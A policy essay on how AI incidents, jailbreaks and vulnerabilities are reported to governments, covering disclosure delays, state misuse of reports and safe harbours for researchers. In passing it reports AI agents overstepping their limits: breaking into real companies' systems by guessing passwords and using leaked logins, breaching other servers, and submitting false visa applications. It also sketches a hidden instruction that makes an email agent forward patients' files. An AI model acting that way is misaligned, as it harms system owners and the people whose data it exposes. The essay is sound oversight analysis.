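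Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip in Philadelphia and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay in "detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. In the Australian case, detection took OpenAI up to 54 of the 83 days. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, like California's, could therefore have shortened the delay by at most nine days in Philadelphia and about 29 in Australia. To shorten the time before discovery, a law would have to set a deadline for developers to review what their agents have done.

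Google's Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company in a hacking exercise. The company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had unintentionally left internet access on. The model guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and used login details from a public code repository to enter two others. It stopped once it identified the companies as real (Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

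Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular had told the developers, and only when a newspaper asked about them. Google says it contacted the affected companies. If it did so promptly, the public delay probably did them little harm, but if it waited, any criminal could have used their weak passwords and exposed login details in the meantime. Other developers lost little from Google's silence, since Anthropic had described the same kind of failure on 30 July. The public and lawmakers lost more, because they didn't know about one of the four companies involved while they were debating how often models break out.

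None of these delays is known to have caused serious harm, so the cases are weak evidence that a deadline of hours would have prevented damage. They are better evidence that developers should tell the owner of an affected system immediately. The owner can usually do more than anyone else to respond, and is the only party to whom a report gives almost no new opportunity for misuse.

### A short warning first, details later

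Staged reporting splits the duty into a brief early warning and one or more fuller reports. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act works this way, while California requires a single report that the developer may amend.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a short notice on 12 August. It could have said that an agent had got into the portal on 19 June through its public reporting interface, that there was no sign so far of access to patients' records, and that the investigation was continuing, and given the name of someone to call. The agency could have closed the interface that day and read a fuller report later.

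OpenAI now takes this view. Kwon told the Australian committee that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and said the company would now notify those affected immediately and send regular updates (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). At the same hearing, on 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". By then, Anthropic had known about the Philadelphia tip for eight days. It told the police the day after the hearing.

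Anthropic's experience suggests that the usual objection to early reports, that they are unreliable, is a better reason to require updates than to wait. Its July report was incomplete, but Anthropic said that the report reflected its current understanding and would be updated. The three incidents it described were real. If Anthropic had waited until it was sure there were no others, readers would have learned of those three on 9 September, 41 days later. The fourth victim had to wait because the first search had missed that incident, and delaying the report would not have reached that victim any sooner.

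Staged reporting works less well when officials take drastic action on the first report they receive, as the US government arguably did with its June 2026 export controls over the Fable 5 jailbreak. An early warning is a good enough reason to check logs or switch off a feature, because both are easy to reverse, but it is a poor reason to withdraw a product from all its users unless the possible harm is extreme.

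Companies also need to know that a short first report is acceptable. The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. Regulators are entitled to a full account eventually, but if they expect one in the first report, companies will delay it until their lawyers are satisfied. A law could require companies to send the first report promptly and be honest about what they don't yet know, with a full account due only in the final report.

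Reporting in stages also reduces the risk from leaks, because the most dangerous details can come last. For a jailbreak, the developer could first report what the method makes possible, which models it works on and whether anyone has misused it. The developer would share the method itself only when the recipient had identified other developers who needed it. For a break-in, the owner of the affected system should have the technical details within a day, but a central agency can usually wait for them until the vulnerability is fixed.

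## Where reports go and how states may use them

A government that learns of an unfixed flaw can help protect the people who use the software, or it can exploit the flaw to break into their computers. When China issued its reporting rules in 2021, analysts warned that its intelligence service would exploit the reported flaws. Researchers have since shown that the service can see companies' reports, but nobody has publicly traced an attack to a specific report.

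### What the Chinese evidence shows

Cary and Del Rosso present solid evidence that an office of the Ministry of State Security and the military contractor Beijing Topsec can see the industry ministry's reports through CNCERT/CC. They also link Topsec to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer, and argue that organisations with ties to hacking would be negligent if they did not use the reports. That is a reasonable guess about incentives, but Topsec's access also has an innocent explanation, because it sells firewalls and needs to know what to block.

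The evidence that Chinese state hackers use the reported flaws is weaker. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* described these hackers using more zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch exists, and called the new rules the "likely" reason. Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Hackers of all kinds were also using more zero-days at the time. The security firm Mandiant counted 80 in 2021, more than double its previous record. Hackers were exploiting one of Microsoft's examples, a flaw in the file-transfer program Serv-U, in July 2021, about two months before the rules took effect.

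In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future compared a vulnerability database that China's Ministry of State Security runs with its American equivalent. The Chinese database usually published vulnerabilities sooner, but it was slow to publish some of the most dangerous ones. It listed one Microsoft Office flaw more than seven weeks after the American database did, and a Chinese hacking group was using the flaw in the meantime.

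In 2018, Recorded Future found that someone had changed the dates on 267 of the slow entries, which hid the delay. This made it harder to believe that severe flaws were slow to appear because they take longer to analyse. But the Office flaw was already public and Microsoft had patched it, so the delay mainly kept Chinese users uninformed. Recorded Future's finding also predates the reporting mandate.

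The closest thing to proof that a state has used such reports comes from a hacking contest. In November 2018, a Chinese researcher won the top prize at the Tianfu Cup with a way to take over iPhones. According to American officials cited by MIT Technology Review in 2021, Chinese intelligence used the method against Uyghurs before Apple released a fix in January 2019.

| Evidence | Grade | Other explanations |
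|---|---|---|
| An intelligence office and a military contractor receive CNCERT/CC's data | Documented access | They may use the data for defence |
| Chinese hackers used more zero-days after the 2021 rules | Correlation | Zero-day use rose worldwide; hackers can also buy flaws or find their own |
| The intelligence service's database was slow to publish dangerous flaws | Correlation, with signs of concealment | Slow analysis, though this does not explain the changed dates |
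| Chinese intelligence used an iPhone flaw from a contest | Reported use, according to officials | Someone else may have found the same flaw, though the timing makes this unlikely |

The iPhone case also shows that a state can obtain vulnerabilities without a mandate. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the 151 companies that are members of the intelligence service's own database supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. The mandate adds flaws the service could not otherwise count on receiving, such as those foreign companies find in their own products.

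The Chinese system may also have defensive benefits. If security companies can read every report, they can update their products to detect attacks before the software's maker has written a patch. American security companies usually learn of a vulnerability only when it enters the public catalogue or someone attacks a customer. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that Chinese companies have such access, but they think the ministry's platform probably improves China's defences.

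On this evidence, China has probably diverted vulnerability reports for spying, though this is unproven. Other governments should take the risk seriously, because reports could pass from the industry ministry to intelligence agencies without any secret arrangement.

### Europe's partial answer to the same worry

In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, more than 50 security experts published an open letter against its draft reporting rule. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a live database of unpatched vulnerabilities. They said that states could use it for spying, hackers could steal it, and researchers might stop reporting flaws to manufacturers if governments learned of them within a day.

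The signatories wanted lawmakers to drop the rule or rewrite it. In their version, makers would report within 72 hours after a patch became available, and agencies could not use or share the reports for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes.

The final Act, adopted a year later, met some of these objections:

- Before a patch exists, the maker has to describe only the general nature of the vulnerability and the exploit.
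- A maker does not have to report a flaw merely because a researcher exploited it in good-faith testing.
- The national CSIRT that first receives a report can delay passing it on, particularly if the maker asks.
- In the most sensitive cases, ENISA initially gets only a summary. One such case is a vulnerability that attackers have exploited in only one country.

Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline and did not add an express ban on intelligence use.

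In December 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act that sets out when a CSIRT may delay passing on a report. A delegated act is a supplementary rule that the European Parliament and the Council can block. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) lists three grounds for delay: the information is too sensitive to pass on, a CSIRT cannot guarantee it will stay confidential, or the reporting platform is down or compromised. The authorities decide, so the Dutch company in the earlier example could ask for a delay but not insist on one.

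These changes reduce the risk of leaks more than the risk of diversion. If the Dutch CSIRT keeps a report to itself, hackers have fewer places to steal it from, but the Act does not expressly stop the CSIRT from telling the Dutch intelligence services. The best protection against both risks is that the early report leaves out the technical details. This may protect less than it did in 2023, because a hacker with a capable AI agent could use a general description to search the product for the flaw.

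### Leaks without any intent to spy

Microsoft shares details of vulnerabilities with security companies shortly before it releases patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In 2025 it investigated whether this programme had leaked details of flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a contest in Berlin that May. According to Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro, partners received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attacks on 7 July, the day before it released the patches, and attributed the campaign to three groups based in China.

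The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves, or learned of them from someone who knew about the contest entry. They could not have worked backwards from the patches, as hackers often do, because the attacks began before the patches were released.

In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped sending sample attack code to partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those partners now get a general written description at the same time as the patch. China's mandate therefore reduced what Chinese security companies learned from Microsoft, whether or not any of them had leaked anything. Similarly, if a country required every company to report jailbreaks it heard about, foreign AI developers might stop warning companies there.

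Security agencies lose secrets too. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Windows exploit that the NSA had developed. A month later, the WannaCry malware used it to disrupt organisations around the world, including British hospitals. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the data, but the break-in shows that moving reports to a civilian agency does not make them safe from theft.

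Cary and Del Rosso add that a shared database of flaws and intrusions would be valuable to foreign spies even if every flaw in it had a patch, because it would show which of their operations defenders had noticed. Similarly, a hostile group that read a government's file of jailbreak reports would learn which of its methods developers had discovered and which were still safe to use.

### How the United States decides whether to keep a flaw secret

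The US government also finds and buys vulnerabilities for its own use. It uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which ones to disclose to the makers. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency with a new vulnerability submits it to a board and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to agree or object. If they cannot reach a consensus, the board votes.

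The board includes intelligence and defence agencies, as well as the departments of Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. It weighs how many people use the affected product, how likely someone else is to find the vulnerability, how useful it is for intelligence, and what would happen to American companies if people learned that the government had kept it secret. Every year, the board reconsiders the vulnerabilities the government has kept secret. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret. It did not say how many it still held.

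The process is a useful model because it brings agencies with a defensive interest into the decision and requires the board to revisit it. But mandatory reporting raises different questions, because a company that has filed a report already knows about the flaw and is probably fixing it. The state has to decide whether its spies may use the flaw before users install the patch, and whether officials may ask the company to delay the fix.

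The default for mandatory reports should be stricter than in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Intelligence agencies should not be able to use these reports unless a board that includes civilian agencies finds a specific and urgent reason. A company that expects its report to help a spy agency break into its customers' systems will write as little as the law allows.

### What a state could gain from AI reports

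A software vulnerability lets its holder into somebody else's computer, while a jailbreak usually gets its holder more help from a model they are already allowed to use. The US government has little need for jailbreaks because it can ask a developer for a less restricted version of its model. A foreign state without such access would gain more. It could use a jailbreak through ordinary accounts to write malware, perhaps for months, because developers can often only partly block a jailbreak.

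Some jailbreaks are much closer to software vulnerabilities. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to sort its email, and a hidden instruction in a message can make the agent forward patients' files. Anyone who knows the instruction can steal files from every organisation that uses the same agent. A spy agency would want this method for the same reason it wants an unpatched flaw in an email server, and the method could stay useful for longer. A report of such a jailbreak needs at least as much protection as a report of a software vulnerability.

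Incident reports can describe ordinary software vulnerabilities in other companies' products. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used several previously unknown ones. A full report to a government would have described them, possibly before the products' makers had written patches.

A report can also reveal a weakness in another country's systems. If the White House directive had already applied in August 2026, when OpenAI learned of the flaw in Australia's Medicare portal, American officials could have known of a way into an ally's government server almost a month before the ally did. If the server had belonged to a rival, those officials would have had a strong reason to exploit the flaw. A mandate should therefore require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system no later than it tells its own government.

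A capability report is less useful by itself, because the state cannot use a capability without the model. Officials can use the report to decide which model to buy, restrict or demand access to, and foreign spies can use it to choose which company to steal from. Unlike knowledge of an unpatched flaw, this information loses value as other developers catch up, not when someone releases a patch.

The supporting evidence may be more dangerous than the result. For example, the test records behind the invented San Francisco company's power-grid result would probably describe vulnerabilities in equipment that real power companies use. The company should send these vulnerabilities to the equipment's makers and give the government a summary.

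### Intelligence and defence officials as recipients

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that ordered AI companies to report incidents, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building the reporting system. The task force's leaders also include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, and the head of the federal government's personnel office, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Clayton's job now extends well beyond intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes him as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

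There are good practical reasons to involve such officials. When a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, as in the earlier example, someone has to judge whether the instructions would work, and the people who can judge this often need access to classified information. An intelligence analyst may also know that a hostile group is already looking for such instructions, and could tell the company that the problem is urgent. A civilian regulator without security clearance could not make that judgment or give that warning.

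National security agencies have also begun to build the necessary expertise. The NSA has a centre for AI security, which contributed to the October 2026 advice on handling AI incidents. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for examining powerful models before release. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) reports that the NSA has a central role in choosing which models to examine. If a different agency received all the incident reports, it would need to hire many of the same scarce specialists or ask the NSA for help.

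The main objection is that these agencies also have an interest in using what they learn. Michael's department contains both the NSA and Cyber Command, which break into foreign networks as part of their work. An analyst who recognises a dangerous jailbreak may work near someone who would like to use it. Neither agency would necessarily misuse a report, but a company or a foreign government has no way to check, and the task force has published no rule on who may read the reports or for what purpose.

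The plan already includes police use of reports. In the statement that Curi and colleagues published in full, the task force told companies to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities". It also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public. Both demands may be justified when a model has submitted false visa applications. As a general rule, though, they mean a company cannot know whether its report will remain confidential, become evidence or appear in the news.

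Michael also has power over the companies that report to him. He has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools if AI companies do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A recipient with such powers will probably get answers quickly, but it will have difficulty convincing companies that it will use a frank report only to fix the problem.

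Supporters of the plan can reply that governments don't need reports to learn what AI models can do, because they can buy the models. In June 2026 the president told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and adapt the best commercial systems for their missions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Officials can also test some models before the public gets them. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the June executive order asks developers for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Michael said he thought companies had all agreed to such examinations for models with a "weaponization capability" (C4ISRNET's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

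This reply is convincing for capability reports on models that are about to go on sale. An agency that has a model for 30 days can find out for itself whether it can attack a power grid, so a report gives the agency little that it could divert. The reply is weaker in several other cases:

- **Internal models.** Developers may use a model for months without offering it to anyone. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. A report may be the first that officials hear of such a model.
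- **Jailbreaks that are hard to find.** A tester may need months of specialist work to discover a method. A month of access would not necessarily reveal it.
- **Incidents at other organisations.** Testing a model does not show which company's server it broke into last week or how.
- **Foreign governments.** A state that cannot buy an American model, or can buy only the public version, would gain far more from a stolen or diverted report than the US government would.

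Access under the June order is also voluntary, so a developer can negotiate what the testers may do with their results. Under a mandate, the law would have to set those terms.

Britain has accepted a similar conflict of interest. Its National Cyber Security Centre, which helps companies deal with attacks and vulnerabilities, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. When GCHQ described its own equities process in 2018, it said it starts from the position that disclosing a vulnerability is in the national interest. The arrangement gives defenders direct access to intelligence, and companies do work with the centre. But they mostly choose what to tell it and can go elsewhere if they distrust GCHQ, a check that a compulsory scheme removes.

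### How well the safeguards would work

Sending reports to a civilian agency would help, since its staff would have no use for an unpatched flaw except to get it fixed. CISA is the obvious candidate in the United States. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that officials could probably copy some existing channels for sharing cyber threats, though they still have much to learn about AI. But choosing a civilian agency is not enough to keep reports from intelligence services. China's industry ministry is a civilian body, and its reports still reach an intelligence service because the rules allow onward sharing.

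Laws can directly limit how governments use the reports they receive. CIRCIA, the 2022 American law on cyber incident reports, lists what federal agencies may do with the information: protect systems, identify threats and their sources, prevent death or serious harm, and prosecute crimes connected to the incident. The list does not include attacking foreign networks. But an intelligence agency could easily justify reading a report to find out who was behind an attack, and once its analysts understand a flaw, they cannot forget it. Limits on use therefore work best when combined with limits on who can read the reports.

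Leaving out the details needed to repeat an attack protects against diversion as well as leaks. This protection doesn't depend on anyone obeying a rule, because an agency cannot misuse a method it never received. But officials then have to trust the developer's description. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, and a short summary from Anthropic would hardly have settled the matter. A developer could instead demonstrate a jailbreak to officials at its own offices without handing over the method, or let an outside tester confirm it.

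A recipient that does need the method can store it separately from the rest of the report. Many officials could then read the summaries, but only a few could open the methods, and the system would record each time one of them did. This would limit what a hacker or a careless employee could expose. It would do little against an agency with a legal right to see everything, so it cannot replace limits on access.

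Public audits could show whether the other safeguards work. Each year, a government could publish how many reports it received, how long it took to warn the people at risk, how many reports it gave to intelligence or police agencies, and whether any agency used a flaw before the developer had fixed it. None of these figures would help an attacker. They would give companies more reason to trust the government than the American vulnerability figures do, because those omit how many vulnerabilities the government has kept secret.

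Finding someone who can check the figures is difficult. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks on how to hold a government accountable for AI it uses mostly in secret. Outsiders have trouble seeing how the AI system works, and secrecy keeps them from seeing what the agency does with it. Secrecy would also keep them from seeing what an intelligence agency did with the reports it received, even if every report were clear.

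The June executive order has the same weakness. According to a project described in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, agencies carry out the order's model assessments internally and measure cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The project proposes independent assessment and published criteria. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues more broadly for independent oversight, now that governments see advanced AI as a strategic national asset.

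An independent body with security clearance could do this work. Bogen told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, that it or a similar agency could ensure that intelligence agencies do not "grade their own homework" on AI. But in January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few to take most formal decisions. A watchdog for AI reports would need members whom the officials it oversees could not easily dismiss.

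### Who should receive what

Most of these safeguards are easier to implement if no single body receives everything. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers report safety-critical information to government, other developers and independent experts. What each recipient gets would depend on how sensitive the information is and what the recipient can do with it.

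The table applies this idea to the three events at the invented San Francisco company. Its allocation goes beyond the 2024 proposal and is only one way to carry it out.

| Recipient | Biological weapon jailbreak | Power-grid result | Break-in at a stranger's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever can fix the affected system | The developer already has the details | Equipment makers get the vulnerabilities found | The server's owner gets all the details immediately |
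| Civilian agency | What the jailbreak makes possible, how severe it is and which models it affects | What the model can do and how the company tested it | A short notice, then a full account once the owner has closed the hole |
| Other developers | The method, if it works on their models | Advice on how to test for the same capability | The fault in the test environment, without the company's name |
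| Independent experts | Enough of the model's answers to judge the danger | Test results | An anonymous account of the causes |
| Intelligence and defence agencies | The answers, if the civilian agency needs help judging them | The summary, and the model itself if the company agrees | The notice, if a hostile state or their own systems are involved |

Under this arrangement, intelligence agencies would still help with the cases that need them, but they would receive information to answer specific questions, not by default. The civilian agency would have to be competent enough to recognise when it needs help. If it sent every difficult report to the NSA, the two would not be separate in practice.

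The hardest entry is the jailbreak method, because several competing developers may need it within days. An industry body could distribute it without giving it to the state. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may allow AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body would have no intelligence mission, and its members could start blocking the jailbreak the same day. But the companies running it might prefer to keep embarrassing reports among themselves, and it could not order a reluctant member to act. The civilian agency should therefore at least learn that the method exists, who has received it and whether each recipient has blocked it.

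## Effects on the researchers who find flaws

Outside researchers find many of the flaws that companies would have to report, and most of these researchers are free to stop looking or to keep their findings to themselves. If a mandate leads them to do either, the government and the makers who could fix the flaws both receive fewer reports.

A mandate can deter researchers in three ways:

- It can bind them directly, so that someone who finds an error in another company's program must tell the state or risk punishment.
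- It can limit what they may publish or send abroad, as China's rules do.
- It can bind only the maker and still make researchers unwilling to tell the maker anything, because the maker has to pass their findings to a state they distrust.

This kind of distrust can affect researchers anywhere. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a second error in the Dutch company's file-transfer program, which some Chinese dissidents use to send documents. She knows the company sells in China and would have to notify the industry ministry within 48 hours. She might warn the dissidents and never tell the company, which would leave its other customers exposed.

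### The study of Chinese researchers' contributions

Chinese researchers find a large share of the world's known vulnerabilities. On one reward platform, they received 10% of what American companies paid in 2021, compared with 15% for researchers in the United States. If the 2021 rules had stopped many of them from reporting flaws to foreign software companies, those companies should have noticed.

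Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) looked for such an effect in *Dragon tails*, a study for the Atlantic Council. They counted how often the security notices of five American software companies credited organisations based in China, and checked for changes at three dates: July 2020, when a draft law first made the reporting duty public; July 2021, when the ministries published the rules; and September 2021, when the rules took effect.

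| Company | Records | Credits to Chinese organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14,740 | No significant change at any of the dates |
| Microsoft | 4,355 | Fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July 2020 and stayed low |
| Red Hat (open-source software) | 3,307 | Fell in April 2017, long before the rules; began to recover in August 2020 |
| VMware | 1,363 | No significant change at any of the dates |
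| F5 | 335 | None in the whole period |

Only Microsoft's figures fell at one of the three dates. Scott and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how many credits Chinese organisations would have received if earlier patterns had continued. The model predicted about 27 a month, but the actual average was about 11. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the model cannot identify the cause. The model also used only one predictor, while the software's developers recommend at least five.

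Qihoo 360, a Chinese security firm, accounts for nearly all of the fall. It earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020, the US Commerce Department had put Qihoo on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed foreign organisations. Scott and colleagues conclude that this listing was the main cause.

The timing supports them. Microsoft usually publishes a vulnerability after fixing it, so researchers had probably reported the ones in its July notices weeks or months earlier. A draft law published on 2 July could hardly have stopped those reports. But Microsoft could immediately stop naming a company under American sanctions. The number of vulnerabilities not credited to a known organisation rose by a similar amount for about five months and then fell. Microsoft may have spent those months working through Qihoo's old reports without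 naming the company, while new reports stopped arriving.

Other explanations fit less well. Microsoft cut some of its rewards in 2020, but other companies kept reporting the type of vulnerability that had made up three-quarters of Qihoo's recent finds. Tencent's credits also fell, from 190 to 11, but a few months later than Qihoo's, and Alibaba's had largely stopped in early 2019. Two smaller Chinese companies more than doubled their credits.

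The study therefore provides little evidence that the reporting rules drove researchers away, and only weak evidence that they did not. The Microsoft analysis covers only about six months after the rules took effect, and reports take time to turn into published credits. Researchers who asked Microsoft for anonymity would also disappear from the Chinese total while still helping to fix Microsoft's products. The study followed only organisations in China, so it could not have detected researchers elsewhere, like the one in Berlin, who stopped reporting flaws to companies that sell in China.

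### A foreign company's missing reports

The foreign company that told Cary and Del Rosso of a significant fall in reports from China is a better source in one respect, because it could count the reports directly. But Cary and Del Rosso do not name the company or give its figures, so nobody else can check the decline.

The company's experience may also have other causes. In 2017, the Ministry of Public Security banned Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been winning large prizes for showing makers how to break into their products. One Chinese security company, Beijing Chaitin, said it would instead prioritize submitting vulnerabilities to the intelligence service's database. Qihoo's chief executive said vulnerabilities should "stay in China". Researchers were therefore already under pressure to keep their findings in China four years before the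 reporting rules.

The industry ministry may also be holding some of the missing reports. If so, the researchers are working as hard as before, but the maker still doesn't receive those reports.

### Alibaba and Log4Shell

On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, who worked on security at Alibaba's cloud business, privately emailed the Apache Software Foundation about a severe vulnerability in Log4j. Apache maintains Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events. The vulnerability, now known as Log4Shell, left 10% of the world's digital systems open to attack, by one estimate. By 9 December, Chen had written again to warn that people were discussing it in security forums.

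Chen told the people who could fix the problem and kept them informed, as finders are expected to do under coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Later that month, the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a cyber threat information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the problem.

It is unclear whether the ministry was enforcing the new rules. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same. The government was also in a wider dispute with Alibaba, which it had fined $2.8 billion that year for breaking competition law, so a company on better terms with the authorities might have received only a warning.

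Even so, the suspension is the best evidence that a reporting duty can extend to the people who find flaws. Alibaba did not write Log4j, so a rule that covered only makers and their own code would not have applied to it. The Chinese rules are vague enough to cover more. Scott and colleagues point out that they do not settle who counts as a provider of network products, or how close a researcher's ties to a provider must be for the duty to apply to her. They suggest that a cautious researcher might tell only the government or wait until the law is clearer, either of which would leave the maker uninformed.

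### Risks that outside AI testers already face

Outside testers of AI models take risks even without a reporting mandate. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. The terms of service for popular models prohibited much of safety testers' work, including jailbreaking. A company could close a tester's account without explanation, or sue.

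The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work, and the artist lost subscriptions worth hundreds of dollars.

Developers could also use two American laws against researchers, one prohibiting unauthorised access to computers and the other prohibiting bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. It is uncertain how either law applies to a jailbreak, but OpenAI had already argued in its copyright dispute with *The New York Times* that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

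Because of these risks, some testers chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones or shared their results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from informal discussions among people who kept doing safety research despite the risks. It cannot show how many others never started.

Reporting a flaw to a government can also be risky. Scott and colleagues describe how Missouri threatened legal action against a reporter who had found thousands of Social Security numbers exposed on a state website.

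### Proposals for a safe harbour

The 2024 paper proposed that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith:

- Under a **legal safe harbour**, the developer would not sue a tester who followed its disclosure policy. Such a policy typically requires the tester to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
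- Under a **technical safe harbour**, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the tester's account. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance, or an independent body could review suspensions afterwards.

Criminals might claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues would base protection on a person's conduct, so someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to harm people would not qualify. This works for the legal promise because a court can examine the tester's conduct later. It is less convincing for protecting accounts, since a developer has to decide within minutes whether to block a user who is asking how to make a nerve agent. Approving testers in advance solves that problem, but only for those an institution is willing to vouch for.

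They also argued that the developer should not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed either company could rely only on that company's goodwill.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes.

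In 2025, Longpre and many of the same researchers published a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It again called for safe harbours, and also proposed standard report forms and shared infrastructure for sending each report to every affected company.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for testing companies' products, turned the legal promise into a standard text that any company can adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that adopters promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else sues them.

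No company can promise that the state will not prosecute. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would not charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. A tester who tricks a model into leaking another user's data is probably doing security research, but it is less clear that the policy would protect a tester who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon.

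Company terms could also discourage a tester from going directly to the government. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy asked researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party without notifying the company. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. Read literally, though, "third party" includes a government agency, so a developer's terms should exempt disclosures to official recipients.

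### What the FLARE-AI team built and found

Some researchers would report a flaw if they knew where to send it. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and surveyed 12 existing systems for FLARE-AI, the 2026 system that sends one report to several recipients. They found that many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

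They identified five problems with the existing systems:

- Researchers have trouble finding the right channel and learning what will happen to a report.
- Each system accepts different kinds of flaws and classifies them differently.
- The forms ask for very different amounts of information, from seven items to 53, and often miss details that developers need.
- Recipients rarely share reports with others who are affected.
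- Few systems explain what to do when the evidence is itself illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has produced.

Only three of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous. A mandate would make anonymity more important, because a researcher may be willing to give a developer her name but not want the developer to pass it to a government.

FLARE-AI requires only six answers, and about two dozen more are optional. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the system rejects the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. For other flaws, it produces a file that the researcher can also download and send herself. It keeps no central copy, so a hacker or a government would find no store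 of unfixed flaws there.

Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team removed confusing terms and added missing options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also did not design it to meet legal reporting duties. This may be an advantage for researchers who distrust the state, because a government agency receives a report only if the researcher selects that agency or another recipient passes the report on.

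### Researchers inside companies

A reporting mandate depends on the developer's own staff, who see more than any outsider. OpenAI's leaders learned too late what one of their teams had noticed about the company's agents in May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. If employees are afraid to raise such observations, a reporting period that begins when the company discovers a flaw may never start.

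California's SB 53 protects some researchers who find flaws. It covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may safely report a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause for their belief, but they don't have to be right.

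Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

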